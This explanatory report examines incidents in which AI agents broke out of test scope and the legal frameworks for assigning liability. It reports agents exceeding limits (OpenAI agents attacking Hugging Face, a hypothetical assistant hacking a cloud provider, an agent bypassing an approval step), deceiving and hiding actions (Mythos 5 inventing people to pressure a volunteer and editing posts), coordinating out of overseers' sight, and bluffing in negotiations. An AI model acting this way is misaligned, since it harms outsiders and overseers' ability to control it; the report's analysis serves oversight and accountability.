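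METR's counts are rough. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and they warn that it made errors and may have been too charitable to the agents. The quotations from the agents' reasoning are stronger evidence than the percentages.

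OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or told its agents what to do if they got stuck. It also had several chances to intervene before the attack, which its technical report describes:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
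- On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software server. They took it offline and fixed the weakness, and testing resumed on July 7.
- By July 8, agents had found a new way to leave messages for one another.

The people in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing information therefore contributed to the breach, but much of it was information OpenAI's own staff needed.

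Training also contributed, and a more complete context record wouldn't undo it. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended routes, and its review found that the agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as one training run went on.

An agent that would ignore an implied or briefly stated limit might still obey a firmer statement of it. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its public products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. The tests changed both together, so they don't show which made the difference.

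OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. It promised stronger security, monitoring and training. It also called the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May and had already taken over the same server in June.

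### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, because they needed it to download tools. As in the other tests, the usual filters against misuse were off.

In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. It hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The instructions had the same kind of gap as the reward function of the robot that knocked over the vase.

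In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

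AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that these people were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. The agent's attempt to hide what it did doesn't show that it knew, because an agent that thought it was in a simulation might also hide its actions from a simulated reviewer. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still acted this way.

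AISI was in the best position to prevent this, by checking the prompts, stating what was out of bounds and monitoring the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It now requires evaluators to justify such access each time. The volunteer who rejected the code had no part in the test and no duty to AISI, yet much of the protection depended on that person's judgement.

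### What the reports show about causes and rates

An incident report can establish what the prompt contained, what the agent did and when staff received a warning. It can also prove that a type of failure is possible. Finding the cause is harder because it requires knowing what would have happened if one of the facts had been different.

Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautioned that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Each model had a different scenario and saw different evidence. The research model may have had better judgement, or it may just have found a clearer sign that its target was real. Researchers could separate these explanations by running each model many times in a sealed copy of the same scenario, with and without the false sentence about internet access.

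That still wouldn't explain where a model's tendencies came from. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover either question.

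The reports also contain numbers that look like failure rates.

| Count | Share | What the larger number includes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | Anthropic's test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet |
| 10 of 122 | 8% | AISI's runs of one evaluation |
| About 700 of 1,200 | 58% | OpenAI agents that were already using the message board |

These shares differ so much partly because they measure different things. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, for example, so the 700 were a much smaller share of the total. The runs also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that others had started, and one of AISI's agents left instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

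The evaluators had asked the models to break into computers and had switched off safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible or appeared to be. The figures are therefore not estimates for ordinary use. A purchasing agent with a clear task and working safeguards would probably attack other companies far less often. But businesses use agents for many more tasks than these tests included, and few businesses will search 141,006 records for mistakes that nobody has reported.

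The laptop company can get a more useful number by testing its own agent. It could tell the agent that a payment tool is a dummy, then show it a realistic bank confirmation and a thank-you from the supplier for the money. The tool would really be a dummy, so no money would move. The company could run this test 100 times and count how often the agent stops to ask whether the tool is live. Even if the agent stopped every time, its true failure rate in that situation could be as high as about 3%, so the company should also keep the limit on payments.

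## How frameworks for responsibility depend on context

Testing an agent can show how often it is likely to go wrong, but not who bears the loss when it does. If the purchasing agent sends $60,000 to the thief, the company still owes the supplier its deposit, because that debt doesn't depend on who was at fault. It is harder to determine whether the company can recover the money from the vendor. An outsider who has no contract with anyone involved has to rely on more general rules, each of which depends on different facts.

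| Basis for liability | Facts it depends on | Result with those facts | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | What each party could foresee and control, what it did, and whether that caused the loss | Whoever failed to take reasonable care pays | The victim usually bears the loss |
| Strict liability | What caused the harm, and whether the law makes someone answer for that kind of product or activity | That party pays, however careful it was | The victim may not know whom to sue |
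| Attribution to a principal | Whose agent it was, and what the principal had authorised | The principal answers for what the agent did | The act may belong to nobody in law |

IMDA's working group compared negligence and strict liability using the midnight case, in which a personal assistant agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers to book a class.

### The midnight case in full

Company Y offers the assistant to the public for everyday tasks such as booking restaurants. Its terms forbid illegal uses and warn that the assistant may take unexpected actions, for which the user remains responsible. The user, Alice, keeps her phone number and credit card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the assistant a secure link to it. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

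One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. The agent hacks into Z's servers, even though Z has industry-standard security. The attack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's written reasoning, it recognised that hacking the servers was a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

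Z and its customers want compensation. They have far more information than most victims would, including a readable account of the agent's reasons, but the group found no clear answer to who should pay.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Z would have to show that someone owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused its loss, and that the loss wasn't too remote. It would also have to prove how much it lost.

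In Singapore, a duty of care requires reasonably foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the parties, called proximity, though policy reasons can still count against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers, but found proximity harder to establish. Y may have been in the best position to stop the agent, but it had no particular relationship with Z. If Y owed Z a duty just because the agent could reach Z's servers, Y would owe one to almost everyone on the internet. On the other hand, developers and providers intend their products for use at scale, and people often expect them to fix security flaws. Some members also thought that a party with more control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind.

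Facts about the deployment could settle this question. If Y had advertised that its assistant worked with Z's storage service, Z would be a known counterparty instead of one website among millions. Similarly, the purchasing agent's vendor knows that the agent will pay its customers' suppliers, a much smaller group than the general public.

For breach, the group started with what each party controlled. The table summarises its suggestions and adds a fact that could change each one.

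| Party | What reasonable care might have required | A fact that could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose known gaps | Tests had shown that the model sometimes acts without asking |
| Provider of the browser tool | Perhaps block harmful websites | The agent used a website already known to be harmful |
| Y | Test whether the agent obeys its users, add approval features, and disclose remaining risks | Y had received complaints about similar behaviour |
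| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and perhaps monitor it | The agent had ignored her before |
| Z | Maintain industry-standard security, and perhaps add defences against agents | Z knew that agents were using its service |

The group proposed comparing Alice with a "reasonable non-technical user". Constant monitoring would be a heavy burden for such a user, and it would have kept Alice awake for a task she had delegated so that she could sleep. The browser tool had worked as designed, so its provider would be at fault only if the provider should have added further safeguards. Z's security affects both whether it shares the blame for its losses and whether it is liable to its customers.

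Members disagreed about how much responsibility model developers should have. Some would limit it to general risks, such as false statements and leaked data, because a developer can't anticipate every use of its model. Others argued that developers should build in strong safeguards because they have the most control over their models. The argument for safeguards is more convincing in the midnight case, because a developer can train a model not to break into servers without knowing anything about Alice's class. For the laptop purchase, limiting the developer's responsibility is more convincing, because the duty depends on the company's own finance rules.

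Z might also be able to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not whose carelessness was responsible. The agent's reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice wouldn't have helped, since it considered her instruction and set it aside. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, and even an accurate explanation might not reveal how much the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt each contributed.

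### The dispute over foreseeability

Z's loss must also be of a type that was reasonably foreseeable when the defendant was careless, though the defendant generally need not have foreseen exactly how the harm came about. IMDA gives the example of a company that uses a trading agent. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it would foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, if only through bad trades. On this view, existing law can often deal with an agent's surprising behaviour because the type of harm it causes is ordinary.

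This argument depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" covers almost anything a trading agent could do wrong, whereas "theft from strangers' accounts" is much narrower. The broad description also obscures who gets hurt, since bad trades mostly harm the company and its clients rather than strangers. IMDA acknowledges that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the way it happens. An assistant with a credit card could foreseeably make an unwanted purchase, but an outage at a cloud provider is harder to fit into the same category. The group thought the break-in was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from everyday errands.

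Some members argued that unpredictability is foreseeable because everyone involved knows that agents sometimes act in unexpected ways. In their view, anyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent has accepted that risk, and giving it a web browser is also a deliberate choice. But if "something unexpected might happen" were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit anything. The group recognised that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the argument was tied to a defined type of harm. The argument also applies to Alice as much as to the model developer, so it doesn't help a court choose between them.

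More specific knowledge of a risk makes it easier to show that a harm was foreseeable. Someone in the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and wanted to release the fix. The head of engineering had to approve it but was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. A company that knows about this case can foresee that an agent might do the same when an approver is absent. After the July attack on Hugging Face, a developer will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into an outside system when its task was blocked. Because foreseeability depends on what people could have known at the time, the record should include the date each party learned of a risk.

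Most of the group thought existing common law could handle many cases involving agents. But they also considered the possibility that everyone in the midnight case had taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the losses with Z and its customers, even if the evidence were complete.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Z wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. One existing form comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. Under its rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land can be liable if it escapes and causes damage, even if they weren't negligent. Some of IMDA's group found this a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were wary of classifying agents as dangerous things.

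Product liability, another form of strict liability, covers harm from defective products. Singapore applies it only in narrow circumstances that don't include losses from AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will cover defects in AI systems that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A claimant still has to show a defect, which requires at least some facts about how the system should have worked.

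For agents, the group considered making several parties liable from the start, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. Z could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, the law could name one party to pay first, which could then recover money from the others.

Z would need much less information under this rule. It would have to prove that Y's agent caused its loss, but not how the developer trained the model or what Y tested. The companies would still argue over those facts when they divided the cost among themselves, but they would have better access to the evidence than Z. Lawmakers would also have to decide in advance which parties and which agents the rule covers.

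Supporters in the group thought this would compensate victims sooner and encourage companies to build safer, more limited products. Opponents worried that harm from an agent could spread widely and unpredictably, and that companies might stay out of some markets to avoid unlimited liability. They also objected that a company with good safeguards would be treated the same as one with none. Other members replied that a careful company still knew it was releasing something unpredictable.

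The objection about careful companies seems overstated, because a company that pays for every loss can still save money by preventing losses. It applies better to users. If Alice never had to pay, she would have less reason to give her agent careful instructions.

The group suggested several compromises, including a cap on damages and a rule limited to high-risk uses or consumer products. Another was to limit liability by the number of steps between the agent and the victim. A one-step limit might cover Z but not the customers whose data leaked from its servers. These limits bring back some of the need for context. For example, an assistant that books restaurants sounds low-risk, but judging its risk requires knowing what else it can do with a browser.

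### Attributing the agent's acts to its principal

IMDA's group discussed agency law only briefly and chose to concentrate on contract and tort. Gervais and Nay (2026) centre their account on agency law in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds, so legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. When an AI agent makes a contract, the principal's decision to deploy the agent can supply the necessary intent. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, already recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" without human review.

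On this account, giving an agent more freedom generally increases the principal's risk. If the company told its purchasing agent to "get the best terms you can", it would have trouble rejecting a contract over a term it didn't expect. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, Gervais and Nay found that agents consistently misled each other without being told to, for example by inventing budget ceilings. A principal is generally responsible for false statements that an agent makes within the scope of its authority, so a company may be responsible for such bluffs. However, Claude Code designed, ran and initially evaluated these experiments with little human guidance, so they need independent confirmation.

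In tort, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Gervais and Nay suggest that broad standing instructions could give an AI agent a similarly broad scope. Alice's agent was doing the job she had given it, which is a reason to attribute the break-in to her. But it disobeyed her instruction to ask first, and Y had designed the agent and its standing instructions. A court would therefore need both Alice's prompt and Y's instructions to decide whose agent it was and what it was allowed to do. If those were missing, the court couldn't use apparent authority instead, because Z never relied on any belief that Alice had authorised a break-in.

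In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) looks instead at how the user and agent worked together. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and would leave pure tool use to the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings. The midnight case looks like autonomous drift, since Alice had no part in planning the break-in. If she had spent an hour with her agent discussing ways around the outage, it might look more like collaborative planning. Applying this approach requires the conversation, which perhaps only Alice and Y have.

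Under a California law signed in October 2025, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't avoid liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how to divide the blame. Y could no longer defend itself in California by saying that the agent acted on its own, but Z would still need the facts to prove its case.

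Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete set of rules for agents in advance, and that courts should adapt agency law case by case. Incomplete contracts pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The drawback is that companies may not know which rule applies to them until someone is harmed and sues.

### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

Sometimes the outcome depends on what a party knew, and when software made the decision, it isn't obvious whose knowledge matters. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

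Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using automated software. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some security credentials, which cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The exchange's software then closed out several customers' positions and placed orders on their behalf to buy Ether at the best available price. B2C2's software was offering Ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, and the exchange matched the orders.

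Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they weren't binding because of unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract if it made a mistake that the other party knew about. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always did exactly what its program prescribed. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, this is why the majority looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They concluded that he wasn't trying to do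 so. He had included the extreme prices partly to keep the software running when the exchange had few orders, and partly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and anything the parties actually learned before the contract was formed. But it refused to imagine two traders meeting at the last moment to review the price, because both sides had chosen a system without such a review.

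The minority would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these trades. In its view, such a trader could only have seen them as the result of a serious error. IMDA warns that this approach could make contracts less certain, because the outcome would depend on what a court later considered reasonable.

Suppose the laptop supplier's website lists a model at $8.70 instead of $870, and the purchasing agent orders 200 for $1,740. Under the minority's approach, the most important fact is the laptop's normal price. Under the majority's approach, a court would need to know why the vendor's programmers designed the agent to accept such offers, and whether any employee noticed the price before the agent placed the order. The supplier would have a much better case if the programmers had designed the agent to search for misplaced decimal points.

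Language models make the majority's approach harder to apply, because the programmer doesn't decide how the agent will respond to each offer. The purchasing agent might write "this price must be a mistake" in its reasoning and order the laptops anyway. *Quoine* didn't address such systems, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when one of them makes a contract. If only the programmer's counts, the company could profit from a mistake its agent had noticed. If the agent's reasoning also counts, the result could depend on an unreliable explanation and on whether anyone had saved it.

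The minority's approach avoids both problems when the price is absurd. It helps less with a laptop at 40% off, which could be a mistake or a sale.

### The five factors of Gervais and Nay

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The answer could vary by area of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

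| Factor | In the midnight case |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The agent chose to break in, although nobody had suggested it |
| Goal persistence | It kept trying to book the class after the outage |
| Inducement of reliance | Y may have encouraged Alice to trust the agent, but Z never relied on it |
| Opacity | The agent's reasoning is readable but may be inaccurate |
| Deployment context | Booking classes isn't a high-risk field, and nothing suggests that Alice is especially vulnerable |

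One experiment tested goal persistence by giving an agent a programming task and introducing failures, such as missing software and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often under the most severe conditions, apparently because they forced it to find a new approach. Gervais and Nay think such findings affect what developers and deployers can be expected to know. A company that gives such an agent wide access and ignores the risk might be reckless, even if it didn't foresee the particular harm.

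Deployment context covers risky fields, such as finance, healthcare and education, and vulnerable users, such as children. Courts would more readily treat conduct as intentional in those settings. A duty depends on much more context than this. Under this definition, a purchasing agent with a live payment tool would have the same deployment context as one with a dummy tool, although the difference might affect other parts of the analysis.

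The factors have no fixed weights, and Jones Walker notes on Mondaq that they aren't part of any recognised legal test. They also don't determine which person or company should pay. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what developers, deployers, integrators and users each decided, which requires most of the same facts as assessing negligence.

The opacity factor reduces what a victim has to find out. If a company can't explain the behaviour of a system it controls, a court might accept weaker proof from the victim. That gives the company a reason to keep better records, which moves part of the burden of collecting context onto it.

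### Harvard's dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They name the four classes after animals because the law has long had to decide who is responsible when an animal bites someone. The examples come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

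| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: an airline's customer-service chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and can't be traced |

The classification needs only two facts, but both depend on the deployment. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The purchasing agent might therefore count as a Pomeranian if its payment tool is a dummy and as a pit bull if the tool is live. Alice's assistant would probably have counted as a Pomeranian until it broke into Z's servers.

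Weinstock describes "domesticity" as a system's relationship to a responsible party or how far someone can control it, but an agent can have a clear owner who is unable to control it. Harvard Magazine presents the July attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, yet those agents undoubtedly belonged to OpenAI, even though it had lost control of them. A victim who wants compensation needs to know who owns the agent, while someone trying to stop an attack needs to know who can shut it down, so a context record should list the two separately.

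Weinstock suggests giving agents digital "collars", identifiers that also list permissions. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. The website would need to check only the collar, so the collar's issuer would have to establish the context instead.

The Harvard group and Gervais and Nay disagree about whether there will be "true wolves", meaning agents with no identifiable person behind them. Weinstock expects that some agents will act through thousands of layers of other agents, until nobody can connect an action to a person. Others may keep running long after their users have forgotten them. Gervais and Nay argue that because AI systems are engineered, unlike animals, their conduct must be traceable to the design choices of an identifiable human principal. But a victim can know that somebody built an agent without knowing who.

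For untraceable agents, Weinstock proposes industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds. A victim could recover money by showing that an AI agent caused the loss, without having to find its owner. These funds would reduce the need for context more than anything else in the framework, but companies whose agents did nothing wrong would help pay. Weinstock also suggests letting people sue these agents much as they sue corporations. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI, partly because a court couldn't fine a system or make it compensate anyone in a meaningful way.

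### Burgess's promise-based account

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) analyzes responsibility using Promise Theory, which Burgess developed to describe systems of independent parts. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. "Agent" here includes people and ordinary programs, and a "promise" is any signal of what an agent intends to do. For example, the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open a door.

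Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this, which makes the receiver of a service responsible for deciding whether to accept it. A language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, but the program around the model is responsible for acting on that response, however bad, because the program could have rejected it. On this view, the software that Y built around the model is responsible for carrying out the model's plan to hack Z.

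The Downstream Principle works well for Tuesday's email, since the company could refuse to accept the new account number. But a thief who deceives a company is also responsible for its loss, which a rule focused only on the receiver would miss. Read literally, the principle might even make Z responsible because its servers let the agent in. Burgess avoids that result by making the agent responsible for cleaning up any harm to third parties.

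He gives an agent's owner "ultimate" responsibility for it and the end user "final" responsibility for choosing to use the whole service. He doesn't say how Y and Alice should split the bill if those responsibilities conflict. He also thinks users take on most of the risk of using a service when they accept its terms, which would support Y's disclaimer even though Alice had little power to negotiate.

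Burgess recognises that promises are often incomplete and depend on the environment. A car may fail to drive because a part broke, because the designer overlooked a situation, or because the driver exceeded the car's stated limits. Finding out which of these happened requires a detailed record of what each party promised and under what conditions, so his account needs as much context as negligence does. Burgess also expects each receiver to have enough context to judge what it accepts. This is reasonable for a company checking a supplier's account number, but much less so for Alice, who couldn't inspect the model behind her assistant.

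Even with good records, it may be impossible to trace a decision to a particular person. Burgess suggests that the law might treat advanced agents first as objects, then as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. Responsibility would then rest with the agent, but Z would still have no one who could pay.

### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would place legal duties on AI agents now, without first making them legal persons. They focus on agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. These agents would have duties about as broad as those of humans, and developers would be required to design them to obey the law. An agent would have to refuse to act illegally even if its principal wanted it to. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the central idea as "legal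 actorship" without personhood, meaning that an agent would have duties but not the full rights of a person.

This could have prevented the break-in. Alice's agent would have needed to know only that it had no permission to enter Z's servers another way and that doing so was illegal. It could have obeyed the law without knowing whether Alice would rather miss the class or how much money Z would lose.

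Many legal duties depend on context. To take reasonable care, an agent has to know who might be harmed, what precautions are available, and which country's law applies. False information could lead it to break the law while trying to obey it, as when Anthropic's test prompts described real systems as part of a simulation. Agents given these duties therefore need the relevant context when they act, and someone else usually has to provide it.

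A duty on the agent would also do little to help Z after a break-in. Z would still need to find a person or company that could pay, and to show why that party should be responsible for what the agent did.

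## Reconstructing what happened and settling gaps in the record

Suppose the $60,000 deposit has gone to the thief. On Wednesday morning, an employee read Tuesday's email, changed the supplier's account number on file and cleared the reported change without phoning anyone. The number in the agent's request then matched the one on file, so the payment tool sent the money. The supplier still wants its deposit, and the company wants to know whether anyone else should bear part of the loss.

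### What an activity log must contain

To settle a dispute about the deposit, the agent's activity log would have to answer these questions.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What had people told the agent to do? | The employee's instruction, the vendor's standing instructions and the company rules the agent had loaded |
| What could the agent do? | The model version, tools, permissions and limits in force at the time |
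| What could it have known? | The full text of every email, file and tool reply it received |
| What did it do? | Each action, with the time, amount and account number |
| Which safeguards ran? | Each check and its result, including checks that someone skipped |
| What did the approver know? | Her name, the time and a copy of the screen she saw |
| Who else was involved? | Any sub-agents and outside services, with a reference number that both sides store |

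The log should contain the text the agent read, not just a link to a page that may change. It should also have entries for skipped checks. Nobody phoned the supplier, so a log of phone calls would be empty, but it would also be empty if the logging had failed. The payment tool could avoid this ambiguity by writing "no confirmed call" next to the payment.

The agent must not be able to edit its log the way one agent in AISI's tests edited its public posts. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint and all the ones after it no longer match. Someone outside the vendor should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, because otherwise the vendor could change an entry and recompute the fingerprints to hide it. These measures don't detect an entry that was false when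 the software wrote it.

### A gap between two logs

To make a payment, the purchasing agent first sends the details to the tool, which returns a preview. The agent then confirms the payment. By Thursday afternoon, the company has collected four records.

| Record | Who keeps it | Entries for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier file | The company | 9:31, an employee's login changes the account number |
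| Approvals | The vendor | 10:47, the manager issues a code for $60,000 to the supplier |
| Agent's activity log | The vendor | 11:02, agent requests a preview and gets the status "ready"; 11:03, agent confirms |
| Payment log | The payment firm | 11:00, tool looks up the account holder, J. Marsh, and returns a preview; 11:01, tool receives the confirmation and sends $60,000 |

The payment firm's clock is evidently two minutes slow, which is easy to correct. The harder problem is that nobody saved the preview. The payment firm logged that it looked up the account holder's name, and the vendor logged that a preview arrived, but neither log shows whether the preview included the name. If it did, the model had a clear warning that the account didn't belong to the supplier.

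Both logs could pass an audit, because each covers everything that happened inside its own system. To record the handover, the sender and the receiver must each save the whole message under the same reference number. The model's developer may have a third copy of this preview, because the vendor's software passes tool replies to the model, which runs on the developer's servers. Model developers often delete customers' data within weeks, so the company should ask for a copy immediately.

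Outsiders usually have much less evidence. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to pause new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. Anyone can put "oai" in a package name, so OpenAI's own logs would be far better evidence.

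### What a model's written reasoning can prove

The agent's log might also contain the reasoning the model wrote before it confirmed the payment. Written reasoning can be good evidence of what information had reached a model. Suppose it includes the sentence "Account holder is J. Marsh, but the manager has approved, so proceed." The name appears nowhere else in the agent's files, so the preview almost certainly included it.

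If the reasoning doesn't mention the name, that proves much less. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the purchasing agent's model could have seen the name and written nothing about it.

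The sentence about the manager also doesn't prove that her approval was the reason for the payment, since the model might have paid without it. Asking the agent on Thursday why it paid won't settle this, because the model would write a new explanation from whatever the vendor's software supplies, which might not include Wednesday's session.

A better method is to rerun the same model on the saved inputs with one thing changed. The vendor could run Wednesday's session 50 times with the account holder's name in the preview and 50 times without it, using a dummy payment tool. If the model stopped in 48 of the runs with the name and only 2 without it, that would be strong evidence that the preview didn't include the name on Wednesday, since the model would probably have stopped if it had. The test is only possible if the vendor saved the other inputs and the model is still available.

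An AI agent's reasoning may not count in law as anyone's awareness, even when it clearly shows awareness. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that to convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, US prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some wrote that they were outside their authorised scope, but no human at OpenAI had told them to attack. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". An agent isn't an employee in law, so to prove what a company knew, a prosecutor needs its employees' messages, test results and security alerts as well as its agents' reasoning.

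### How one missing fact changes the shares

The missing preview could change who should bear the loss. Three safeguards might have saved the deposit:

- The company could have phoned the supplier, which would have been enough on its own.
- The payment tool could have included the account holder's name in the preview.
- The model developer could have trained the model to stop when that name doesn't match the supplier's.

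If the preview didn't include the name, the last two safeguards would have worked only together, because the model can't compare a name it hasn't seen, and showing it the name doesn't help unless it makes the comparison.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the loss according to each party's average contribution to preventing it. To calculate that contribution, one adds the three safeguards one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which one first makes the payment safe.

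| Order in which the safeguards are added | Whose safeguard makes the payment safe |
|---|---|
| Company, developer, payment tool | Company |
| Company, payment tool, developer | Company |
| Developer, company, payment tool | Company |
| Payment tool, company, developer | Company |
| Developer, payment tool, company | Payment tool |
| Payment tool, developer, company | Developer |

The company's safeguard is decisive in four of the six orders, so its share is four-sixths of $60,000, or $40,000. The developer and the payment firm get $10,000 each.

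If the preview did include the name and the model ignored it, the payment firm had done its part, so either the developer's safeguard or the company's phone call would have been enough on its own. Whichever of the two comes first in the order is decisive, and each comes first in half of the orders.

| Did the preview include the name? | Company | Model developer | Payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
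| No | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Yes | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

If the preview included the name, that one line of text would triple the developer's share. The developer would be $20,000 worse off, and the company and the payment firm would each be $10,000 better off. The parties therefore have different reasons to want the preview found.

If the preview never turns up, one option is to average the two rows. If the rows are equally likely, the company's share is $35,000, the developer's is $20,000 and the payment firm's is $5,000. Civil courts generally treat a disputed fact as true if it is more likely than not, rather than averaging, so a small piece of evidence that raises the probability from 49% to 51% could shift the whole $20,000.

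Mu and Najib use Shapley values for cases where safeguards can fail. At the snowy junction in their example, a crash is certain if neither car brakes and still has a probability of 0.12 if both do. Only the remaining 0.88 can be attributed to the cars' choices, and Mu and Najib assign 0.64 to the car with better brakes and 0.24 to the other. Similarly, if all three safeguards together would have missed one theft in ten, only $54,000 of the $60,000 deposit would be left to divide, because the safeguards could not have prevented the other $6,000 of the loss.

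Courts do not apportion losses by this formula. In England and Singapore, for example, a court that divides damages between several wrongdoers decides what is "just and equitable" given each one's responsibility for the damage. It can consider that the company broke its own finance rule, or that the developer had no duty to check account names. The formula omits both facts, as well as the thief and what each safeguard would have cost.

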